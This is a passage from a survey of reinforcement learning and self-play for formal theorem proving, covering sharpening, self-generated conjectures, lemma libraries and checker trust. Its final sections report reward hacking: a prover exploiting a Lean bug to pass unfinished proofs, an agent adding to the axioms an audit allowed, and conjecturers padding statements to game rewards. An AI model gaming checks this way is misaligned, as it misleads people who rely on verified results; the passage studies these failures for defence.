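In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in informal mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised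 the average success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, improved performance at every number of attempts.

With so many attempts, a base model might guess some answers by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result on those problems, though the sample is small.

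Verma (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, based on training runs on one or a few GPUs. But short or small runs may not be a fair test, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep its outputs varied. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed to solve at every number of attempts they tested. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model was weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can do this, using a curriculum.

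Models may gain new abilities by combining old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), models that already knew some simple functions learned to apply them in sequence through reinforcement learning. They could then handle longer sequences than they had trained on. A prover that can use induction and prove inequalities might learn to combine those skills by the same method.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why the results differ. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do, neither already easy nor still out of reach.

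Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. If training raises a success rate from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the base model could already solve the problem in principle, but it would need too many attempts to be practical, so in practice the ability is new. The evidence for sharpening therefore applies to particular training runs and numbers of attempts, and does not establish a permanent limit.

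### Rare proofs in Lean

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tested for sharpening in formal proving, where a model can't succeed just by guessing the answer. They trained a DeepSeek prover with GRPO on 9,600 statements, with 32 attempts at each. An earlier search that used a great deal of compute had already proved nearly all of these statements. On 200 other theorems, the trained prover proved more than the original when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer when each had several hundred.

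To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by how likely the original model was to write them. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never that of the least likely. The GRPO formula gives all correct proofs of a theorem the same advantage, so the researchers attribute this bias to how the optimizer updates the model.

Proofs that a prover rarely finds matter most when it gets many attempts. If training raises the success rate per attempt on a theorem from 50% to 60%, the prover gains ten percentage points with one attempt and practically nothing with 512. If training raises a rate of 1 in 512 by the same proportion, a fifth, the gain with one attempt is negligible, but the chance of finding a proof within 512 attempts (pass@512) rises from 63% to 70%.

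Their remedy is to give a smaller reward for proofs the model was already likely to write. In a group of 32 attempts, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely attempt and about 0.99 if it is the least likely, while a failed attempt gets 0. Making several updates on each batch of attempts also helps. The first update can bring the likely proofs to the limit on how far their probability may change, so later updates act on the rare ones.

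| Training method | Statements proved during training (of 9,600) |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Reward for rare proofs | 8,023 |
| Both changes | 8,065 |

The model saw each statement only once, so these counts measure its performance on problems it had not yet trained on. The reward for rare proofs greatly improved results with many attempts but made them slightly worse with one or two. The three modified versions also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, but He and colleagues found that this made little difference by itself.

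At least part of the sharpening in Lean therefore comes from the training method and can be fixed. Even the best version left 1,535 statements unproved, though at least 1,291 of them have known proofs. The fix makes the model write rare proofs more often, but it can't reward proofs the model never writes.

### Rewarding the valid steps of a failed proof

A failed proof often contains correct steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean's error messages to reward those steps. Every tactic in a successful proof gets the full reward. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one reward, and the tactic with the error and all later tactics get a different one.

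In a failed version of the proof that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, the model proves the first claim, h1, correctly with `sq_nonneg`. It then tries a tactic that fails on the second claim, h2, and ends with `linarith`, which would work if h2 had a proof. Only the proof of h1 gets credit. The `linarith` step gets no credit, even though nothing is wrong with it, because it comes after an error.

Kim and Yun turn these rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average success rate, then add the result to the usual GRPO advantage at the start of each tactic. When every attempt fails, the average and the GRPO advantage are both zero, but the tactic rewards remain, so the method provides a training signal even for problems the model never solves.

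The measured gains are modest. The table shows results for two provers with 7 billion parameters, each given 64 attempts per problem. ProofNet is a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Prover | miniF2F before | miniF2F after | ProofNet before | ProofNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | 56.7% | 59.2% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP | 57.2% | 57.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |

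The largest gain, 2.5 percentage points, is about six problems. The gains are likely small in part because a valid step isn't always useful. Lean accepts the tactic that turns 2 + 3 = 5 into the unprovable 2 + x = 5, so this method would reward it. A model could learn to write long passages of valid Lean that bring it no closer to a proof. A critic could distinguish useful steps from merely valid ones, but the hardest problems have no finished proofs to train it on.

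### Where the gains stop

On a fixed set of problems, a prover that trains on its own proofs eventually runs out of useful problems. It learns little from problems it always solves, and those it never solves give at most a weak signal about valid steps. More attempts can solve some of the harder problems, but the computation required rises quickly. If each attempt takes 6,750 tokens, as with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and one in a million succeeds, a proof takes about 6.8 billion tokens on average, which is more than the Claude agents used to formalize all of Fermat's Last Theorem.

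How soon a prover reaches this point depends on the model it starts from and how varied its attempts remain. Better training rules can preserve rare proofs, and longer training on varied tasks can sometimes teach a model to combine skills in new ways. If a proof needs an idea or a library fact the model doesn't know, the model may need outside help, such as a stronger model's solutions or access to a library.

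AlphaProof's results suggest that the supply of suitable problems is often the tighter limit. When extensive search stopped producing proofs for some problems, AlphaProof made further progress by training on easier versions of them. But its 80 million training statements all came from problems people had written, and the easier versions were based on problems people had supplied. To keep improving without that help, a prover would also have to generate its own useful problems.

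## Can a prover set itself useful problems and build its own theory?

A program can generate true statements without limit. Once it has proved that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a, it can add "or a = 7" to get another true statement, and then keep adding alternatives. Hard true statements are almost as easy to generate. A program can multiply two large primes and state that the product isn't prime. A prover that isn't given the factors could search for them for years, but finding them would help it little in proving other theorems.

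Counting a prover's successful attempts at a problem shows whether the problem is provable and suitably hard. Nobody has an equally easy test for whether the problem will help with anything else, and the systems below differ mainly in what they use instead.

### Starting from axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes MINIMO, a system given only the axioms of a single area (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). Its language model starts with random weights and would otherwise write gibberish, so a parser restricts it, symbol by symbol, to text that can still become a well-formed statement. In each round, the model writes 200 conjectures, tries to prove them with a tree search, and trains on the results. It also learns which proved statements were hard, so that it can try to write hard ones in the next round.

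At first, the search proves only 10–20% of the conjectures. MINIMO trains on whatever else a failed search proves, as Szegedy had proposed. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may derive 2 + 1 = 3, which gives MINIMO both a proof and an example of a true conjecture. Without these extra examples, training tended to collapse, and MINIMO proposed only easy conjectures.

Over five rounds, MINIMO proved conjectures that needed longer proofs.

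| Area | Average proof length, early and late | Longest proof, early and late |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 and 5 steps | 4 and 9 steps |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 and 4.21 steps | 5 and 11 steps |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 and 3.35 steps | 4 and 7 steps |

It also got better at proving theorems people had chosen, although it never trained on them. These were 35 theorems from a logic textbook and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m.

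But most of the harder conjectures were just longer. In group theory, where e is the identity element (multiplying anything by e leaves it unchanged), an early conjecture was e = e. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). The proof takes nine steps, yet a student would immediately see that both sides equal e. Poesia and colleagues blame MINIMO's fixed library. Because MINIMO never uses an earlier theorem as a lemma, it has to prove every statement directly from the axioms. Proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them, so deeper theorems soon become too hard for it to prove.

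### The Self-play Theorem Prover

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) started from human mathematics instead. Its Self-play Theorem Prover is one language model with two roles. As conjecturer, the model receives a proved theorem, its proof and one lemma used in the proof, and writes a related statement. It first learned to do this by imitating pairs of theorems from library files, chosen because their proofs share a lemma. As prover, it makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each still unproved statement in Lean Workbook, the collection of translated problems. Conjectures never outnumber these unproved statements, so they use at most half of the attempts.

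The prover trains on its correct proofs, as in expert iteration. The conjecturer trains on those of its own conjectures that pass three tests:

- **Difficulty.** Between 1 and 8 of the 32 attempts succeeded.
- **Relevance.** The proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer received.
- **Elegance.** The statement isn't very long for its proof. STP divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement and drops the lowest 20%. A statement of 400 characters with a proof of 40 gets 0.1, while a statement of 60 characters with a proof of 120 gets 2.

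STP then gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved Lean Workbook statements. Otherwise, training could narrow the conjecturer's output to a single topic that earns reward.

One seed theorem was that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. The conjecturer used it to produce 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but has a similar proof. Another conjecture was that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. The remainder is always 0, so this conjecture is needlessly weak.

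In Lean, STP ran for 48 rounds and generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of Lean Workbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system, which had used expert iteration. Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration from their own starting model, and it improved much more slowly than STP. They checked 20 of the remaining statements by hand and found only 7 provable. This suggests that about 54% of the collection is provable, though the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 69%. On that estimate, STP had proved roughly half of the provable statements.

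The conjectures helped by giving the prover correct proofs to learn from. At one point in a similar run with Isabelle, only 131 of the 2.5 million proofs it generated for unproved Lean Workbook statements were correct, but it proved at least 47% of its conjectures. A model retrained on proofs of both conjectures and Lean Workbook statements solved 2–3 percentage points more of the problems in two other sets, miniF2F and ProofNet, than one retrained without the conjectures, a modest gain given that the prover invented millions of them.

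### Adding a guide

STP's filters use simple measurements, and a conjecturer that trains for long enough can learn to satisfy them with worthless problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied what happens in much longer runs on a small set of targets, 3,323 Lean problems. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of a DeepSeek prover with 7 billion parameters:

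1. For each unsolved target, the Conjecturer writes a simpler statement that should help to prove it.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and trains on correct proofs of problems it solves no more than half the time.
3. The Guide scores each new statement for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The Conjecturer trains on a reward that multiplies a solve-rate reward by the Guide's score.

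The solve-rate reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the Solver succeeds. The reward is zero if the Solver never succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in its batch. The Guide gives up to five points for relevance, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is highly complex, the whole score is zero.

Suppose the target is 10a ≤ 28a² + 1. The successes and Guide scores below are invented.

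| New statement | Successes in 8 | Solve-rate reward | Guide score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ (a − 5/28)² | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 12a ≤ 36a² + 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| ba ≤ ca² + 1 whenever b² ≤ 4c | 2 | 0.75 | 8 | 6 |
| a⁴ + 3 < 2a, or 9a ≤ 25a² + 1, or a² = 11, or a³ < −8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

Without the Guide, the last statement would earn the most. Bailey and colleagues saw this happen on a large scale when they removed the Guide. The share of statements whose conclusion was a list of alternatives rose from under 10% to more than 80%, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times their normal length. A likely reason is that such a list is provable if just one alternative is true, but the Solver has to find out which, so it succeeds less often even though the proof requires no new mathematics. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer produced far more solvable problems than the full system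 did, but the Solver solved fewer targets.

**Long-run curves.** To compare methods over long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved after C generated proofs:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting share, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of proofs at which the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how quickly it rises.

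| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | ceiling of 65.5% |
| Conjecturer never trained | worse than with no Guide, but better than reinforcement learning on the targets alone |
| Conjecturer never sees the targets, and no Guide | no better than reinforcement learning alone |

The full system's ceiling was 7% higher than that of the best reinforcement learning method without self-play, and the system passed that method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. The Guide's contribution is less certain, because it raised the ceiling by only 1.6 points, and the fitted ceilings vary by about 1.1 points when random halves of the data are left out. But the version with the Guide was also ahead throughout training, which makes a chance result less likely.

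The untrained Conjecturer failed because it kept producing problems from the same range, which the Solver soon mastered. AlphaProof also uses a fixed model to write the variants of a hard problem that it trains on, so it may reach the same limit if training continues long enough. The Conjecturer that never saw the targets produced many difficult, solvable problems, but these did not help at all in solving the targets.

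Self-play can also break down when the Solver's proofs lose variety. When Bailey and colleagues trained the Solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, it soon wrote nearly the same proof on every attempt, so it solved each problem either always or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than CISPO without self-play.

After generating 6.3 million proofs, the small Solver had solved more targets than a DeepSeek prover with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the Solver, which by then had made about 1,600 attempts at each target while training on them. More impressively, self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that reinforcement learning alone never solved, although it generated twice as many proofs. Self-Guided Self-Play also overtook STP, but only after about a million proofs,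 so a shorter test would have favored STP.

The system still depends on human judgment. People chose the original problems, and the researchers wrote the Guide's rubric after reading many generated statements and noting their flaws.

### Conjectures that make a proof possible

Another way to judge a conjecture is to check whether it helps prove a given theorem. Gauthier and Urban (2025) did this for proofs by induction in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*. The difficulty in such proofs often lies in choosing what to prove. Suppose the theorem is that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. Direct induction fails because adding the next odd number to an unspecified square need not give a square. The prover can instead use a stronger statement, called an induction predicate, that the sum is n². The induction step is then easy because n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

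Gauthier and Urban worked with 16,197 problems derived from the OEIS. Their loop starts with no examples and repeats four steps:

1. Train a network to predict, from a problem, the predicates that helped to solve it.
2. Generate many new predicates for all the problems.
3. Give them to Z3, an automated prover that is good at arithmetic, for quick attempts.
4. Keep the best predicates for each solved problem, preferring small ones that lead to fast proofs.

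The loop solved 5,565 problems, or 34%. Three leading provers, Z3, CVC5 and Vampire, had solved 2,265 with 60 seconds per problem. The totals don't compare equal amounts of computation, because the loop had many rounds of training and those provers didn't. An uninformative predicate is unlikely to last in this loop, because it has to help prove something else. However, the loop depends on problems supplied from outside and doesn't generate more.

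### When would the supply of theorems keep growing?

The exponential growth that Chen and Li proved for their graph of theorems rests on five assumptions:

1. The system starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. After training on a collection of proved theorems, the prover succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small share ε of them.
3. Its success rates on neighboring theorems differ by at most p/2.
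4. The conjecturer can list the neighbors of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite, and every finite set of theorems has many connections leading out of it. More exactly, there is a number κ such that the connections of all the theorems in the set, added up, are never more than κ times the connections that leave the set.

The first four assumptions let the system take one step. If the prover succeeds on a theorem with probability p, it succeeds on each neighbor with probability at least p/2, so it can find proofs of the neighbors and train on them. The fifth keeps the steps from circling back over old ground. After t rounds, the number of theorems the prover can prove is then at least

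constant × [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

In a tree where every theorem has three neighbors, κ is 3 and the lower bound grows only if ε is below about 5.6%. Even small failures in training can greatly slow this growth. The bound doubles about every seven rounds when ε is 1%, but takes 59 rounds to double when ε is 5%.

**Why conjectures become artificial.** The theorem counts every provable statement equally, so a prover could satisfy it by proving endless variations on one idea. Chen and Li think this is related to the overcomplicated conjectures that MINIMO and STP generate. They propose measuring a prover's diversity by how many theorems lie within a few steps of those it can prove. By this measure, a prover whose theorems are spread across several clusters has more within reach than one that can prove equally many theorems in a single cluster.

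Clusters also explain how a conjecturer gets stuck. Suppose each theorem has 999 neighbors in its own cluster and 3 in other clusters. A conjecturer that moves to a random neighbor leaves the cluster only 0.3% of the time. Chen and Li's improved conjecturer is more likely to pick neighbors that lead to different parts of the graph, and in this example it would leave about three-quarters of the time. They prove this kind of advantage only for an idealized family of clustered graphs and report no experiments.

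**How the assumptions compare with the experiments.** In the tree example, the prover must be able to prove at least 94% of the new conjectures in each round. STP could reliably prove only about 47%. Its conjecturer evidently takes larger steps than the theory allows, and some of its statements may be false. Dong and Ma also occasionally had to retrain their model from its starting point because it could forget earlier skills, which makes the assumption about training look optimistic.

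The fifth assumption matters most, and the results of Bailey and colleagues suggest it fails in practice. Adding an irrelevant alternative to a theorem usually gives another theorem of similar difficulty, so every theorem probably sits in a dense cluster of pointless variants. A conjecturer that stays in such clusters would keep producing new problems the Solver can learn to solve, but the Solver would make no progress on the targets. This happened when the Conjecturer was not given the targets. But nobody has measured κ for real mathematics, and a ceiling on a fixed set of targets doesn't rule out exponential growth in the number of theorems overall.

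The theory also leaves out combining theorems, which mathematicians do all the time. Chen and Li's conjecturer turns one theorem into another, so it can't use "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" together to conjecture that X implies Z.

### Do the results accumulate?

A self-play prover keeps what it learns in its weights, whereas a mathematician also keeps theorems and uses them to prove others. The Claude agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem built up layers of lemmas in this way, but they had human-written accounts that showed which lemmas they would need.

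*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes an early attempt to make a language model build such a library by itself. One part of the system wrote Isabelle proofs and requested lemmas that might help. Another part proved the requested lemmas, adapted old ones and stored the results for use on any problem. The library grew to more than 20,000 lemmas, and the system's developers credited this growth with better scores on miniF2F.

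Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined the logs of the prover's successful attempts. Only 1,233 of the lemmas, about 6%, had been shown to the part that wrote the final proofs. Exactly one lemma appeared word for word in the solutions to two problems. They also ran a version that could not share lemmas between problems, and on a small test of 12 problems it solved only one fewer than the original.

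The model might have benefited indirectly, by adapting old lemmas rather than copying them. The same three researchers tested this in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025). They found that the model did borrow from the lemmas it was shown, but each lemma tended to be useful for only one problem. They also estimated that each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation as an attempt with Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which has no library. With GPT-4o mini and equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% of miniF2F, and the simpler method solved 35.9%. The gap was smaller with stronger models, but LEGO-Prover still had no clear advantage. The benchmark may partly explain this, since competition problems come from many topics and Isabelle's own library already covers the facts they share.

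Newer systems are more selective about what they keep. LeanAgent, from 2024, retrains the network that retrieves facts from the library, so its experience affects which facts a prover receives. Si later helped develop *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which keeps fewer than 100 lemmas, so all of them fit into the model's prompt. It alternates between a "wake" stage, in which it tries to prove about 100 training problems from one area and collects the intermediate results, and a "sleep" stage. In the sleep stage, it groups similar results, uses a language model to propose a more general lemma that covers each group, and keeps the lemmas it can prove. When the library is full, it deletes the lemmas it has used least.

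Zhang and colleagues compared DreamProver with Hilbert, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in both.

| Area | Problems | Hilbert | DreamProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 154 | 95 | 110 |
| Number theory | 106 | 24 | 44 |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 17 | 27 |

Averaged over the tests, DreamProver's proofs were also half as long and used 48% fewer tokens, not counting the tokens used to build the library. The two systems differ in other ways, so this table alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from stored lemmas. The lemmas are mostly well-known theorems, so DreamProver usefully selects and restates knowledge that suits an area, but it hasn't built new theory.

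*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) saves results even from failed proofs. Whenever the system proves a subgoal, it turns the result into a general lemma, with the local variables and assumptions written out as conditions. If a later goal matches the lemma's conclusion, the system applies the lemma, and any condition it can't prove immediately becomes a new subgoal. The system also scores unfinished proofs by how much Lean has already accepted. A plan with four equally weighted lemmas, three of them proved, gets 0.75, so the search can favor it over a plan with only one proved.

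With Claude Opus 4.8 and the same budget for each problem, ProofEvolve solved an average of 57.8% of problems on three benchmarks, and LEAP solved 50.5%. LEAP shares lemmas only within a single problem, but the two systems also search differently, so Ye and colleagues tested the library separately. They collected 5,546 proofs that their prover had found for one set of Lean Workbook theorems, and used them to help prove 744 others. Retrieving relevant proofs raised the success rate by about four percentage points, or roughly 30 theorems. Retrieving random ones made no difference, so the gain didn't come just from having more text in the prompt. The effect is small, but it is better evidence of reuse than LEGO-Prover's scores.

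### New definitions and interesting theorems

Theories also need definitions. Without the word "prime", a mathematician would have to spell out the condition in every theorem about primes, and would be less likely to notice what those theorems have in common. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician proposed on its own concepts such as prime numbers, and conjectured that every number has only one factorization into primes. It evaluated its ideas using built-in principles and evidence from examples, as Poesia and colleagues recount, and it didn't try to prove its conjectures.

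Current self-play systems, by contrast, prove what they conjecture but do little to invent definitions. MINIMO can't add to its starting definitions, and the libraries of DreamProver and ProofEvolve contain only lemmas. A kernel gives little help with definitions, because a definition has no proof to check. Lean would accept a definition of "numbers that are prime or divisible by 77" as well as one of primes. A definition's usefulness shows only later, in how many theorems it makes shorter or easier to find. In their July 2026 survey, Jiang and colleagues list generating concepts and conjectures among five priorities for the field.

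Several of the rules above can serve as rough measures of how interesting a statement is, but each has obvious exceptions. STP's ratio favors short statements with long proofs, so Fermat's Last Theorem would score very highly. The statement that there are exactly 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion would too, because proving it takes an enormous calculation, but it has no notable consequences. DreamProver keeps the lemmas it uses most, but the fact that squares are never negative is used constantly and isn't interesting. Chen and Li's diversity measure rewards a prover for reaching many other theorems, whether or not those theorems matter.

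The Guide's score avoids some of these problems because it is tied to a target. But the Guide does not learn as the Solver improves, so its standard for a helpful problem stays the same. Bailey and colleagues doubt that a fixed Guide will be enough for the hardest targets. They suggest training it on the history of each run, giving high scores to problems that were soon followed by a solution to their target. People would still have to choose the targets.

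## Can the checker's verdict be trusted as a training signal?

Every training loop in the last two sections keeps the proofs that a proof assistant accepts. An accepted proof can mislead in three ways. The formal statement may not mean what its author intended, the code may not prove that statement from the standard axioms, or the kernel may have a fault.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

In November 2026, a month after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask before trusting a Lean proof, particularly one that an AI wrote. They come from the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

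1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

For the first question, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles:

`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

A Lean statement that no natural numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can spot this error in a one-line statement, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

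The code may also prove a different theorem from the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

Compiling the code can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

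A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem, because the proof may contain the placeholder `sorry` or rest on an added axiom. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index Reservoir, guards against both. The user supplies a trusted file containing the statement, and Comparator checks that the submitted file proves the same statement using only permitted axioms. Checking the axioms doesn't catch an unproved claim that appears as an extra assumption in the theorem. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026), about a large formalization in quantum complexity theory, notes that catching such assumptions requires other checks and mathematical review.

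Definitions that appear only inside a proof need less scrutiny than those in the theorem's statement. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines an objection that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses a condition that always holds. The condition's name occurs in ten statements and twelve proofs. But the main theorem is Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so a badly named condition elsewhere can't change what the theorem means.

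*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, which a language model writes, applies Buzzard's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. It reports that six kernels accepted every file, but that thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

### Kernel faults in 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. The code contained no `sorry`, but it relied on a missing check in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, as Lean's creator recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

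The table combines that account with three sets of release notes from the Lean Language Reference: *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Nanoda is an independent kernel for Lean, written in another programming language.

| Faults in Lean | Found by | Fixed | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | July 22 release | Comparator was not affected |
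| one (Collatz) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | July 28, an hour after the report | an outdated nanoda accepted the proof because of a separate bug |
| several | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with a security model | by August 1 | nanoda caught all of them |
| three | Selsam, with internal OpenAI models | September 14 release | nanoda caught one and missed one; the third affected only kernels that use Lean's runtime |

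All of these faults required deliberately constructed input, so they cast little doubt on ordinary proofs.

Rocq had faults too, though the notices don't credit AI with finding them. The Linux distribution Fedora opened a report on one in August and closed it six weeks later with a new version of Rocq (Red Hat Bugzilla, *Bug 2523147*, 2026). A proof that exploits another fault gets past Rocq's built-in list of a proof's assumptions, but a standalone checker rejects it, according to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking*. Rocq's developers listed that fault as not yet fixed.

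Independent checkers can catch errors that a proof assistant's own kernel misses, as nanoda's results on the faults that Selsam found show. Two separately written kernels can still make the same mistake, as the fault that nanoda missed in September shows. Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, knew of no case of a checker catching an error that the kernel had missed when writing *Why is it all in the kernel?* in the week of the Collatz episode. Paulson prefers kernels so small that features such as recursive data types lie outside them.

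Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and one command runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. De Moura warns that external checking doesn't yet scale to the largest projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines. But it has worked on at least one very large proof. In November, nanoda checked about 1.5 million declarations from the Riemann hypothesis archive and found no errors.

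### Why a training loop is more exposed

People can run all these checks on a single important theorem. But a training run produces far more proofs than anyone will inspect, and it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the checker accepts.

Suppose one attempt in a million exploits a fault in the checker. A run the size of STP's, with 241 million proofs, would include about 240 such attempts. If one of them is the only success in a group of 32, GRPO gives it an advantage of 5.6, the highest possible for a group of that size. An exploit is most likely to be the only success on very hard or false statements, where valid proofs are rare or impossible. Training could spread the exploit quickly, because a trick that makes the checker accept anything works on every statement, while a real proof idea helps with only a few related theorems.

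Something like this has happened, though through the software around the kernel rather than the kernel itself. Ren and colleagues reported that their smaller model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, exploited a bug in an old version of Lean that hid the warning about unfinished proofs. Vamshi and Yang later listed the axioms behind every accepted proof from that model and two other provers in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026). They had to discard some of the DeepSeek model's PutnamBench solutions, even though the discarded solutions had compiled and passed a text scan for `sorry`.

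| Attempts per problem | Discarded from independent sampling | Discarded from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang found no such proofs from the other two provers. The best legitimate result with 32 attempts was 26 problems, by a different model, so counting 11 false solutions would badly distort a comparison. They don't attribute the higher counts to the search. The weights of the model that produced the false proofs were fixed during these tests, so it must have learned to produce them in earlier training.

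An agent with access to the project's files can also weaken the check. During the quantum complexity formalization, an agent added to the list of axioms that the audit allowed. Another audit caught the change 14 minutes later. This was the only recorded case in the project.

A slow, strict checker is practical if it rechecks only the proofs that a fast tool has accepted. On hard statements nearly all attempts fail, as in STP's run with Isabelle, so very few proofs would need rechecking. *AXLE* (2026) describes a fast tool that rejects unapproved axioms but, to save time, assumes that every declaration reached the kernel by the normal route. Developers can also attack the checking code themselves before training starts, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes for reward programs in general.

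### How often translations change the meaning

When a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, a kernel cannot check whether the statement is faithful. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models get the statement wrong by having them translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language-model judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. Only one judge was available for the two newest models.

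| Translator | Compiled | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one reply | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one reply | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one reply | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Error messages raised the number of faithful translations from 45 to 127, but they also raised the number that compiled but failed the judges from 9 to 76. GPT-5.2 produced these valid statements with the wrong meaning just by revising its output until Lean accepted it, without any training.

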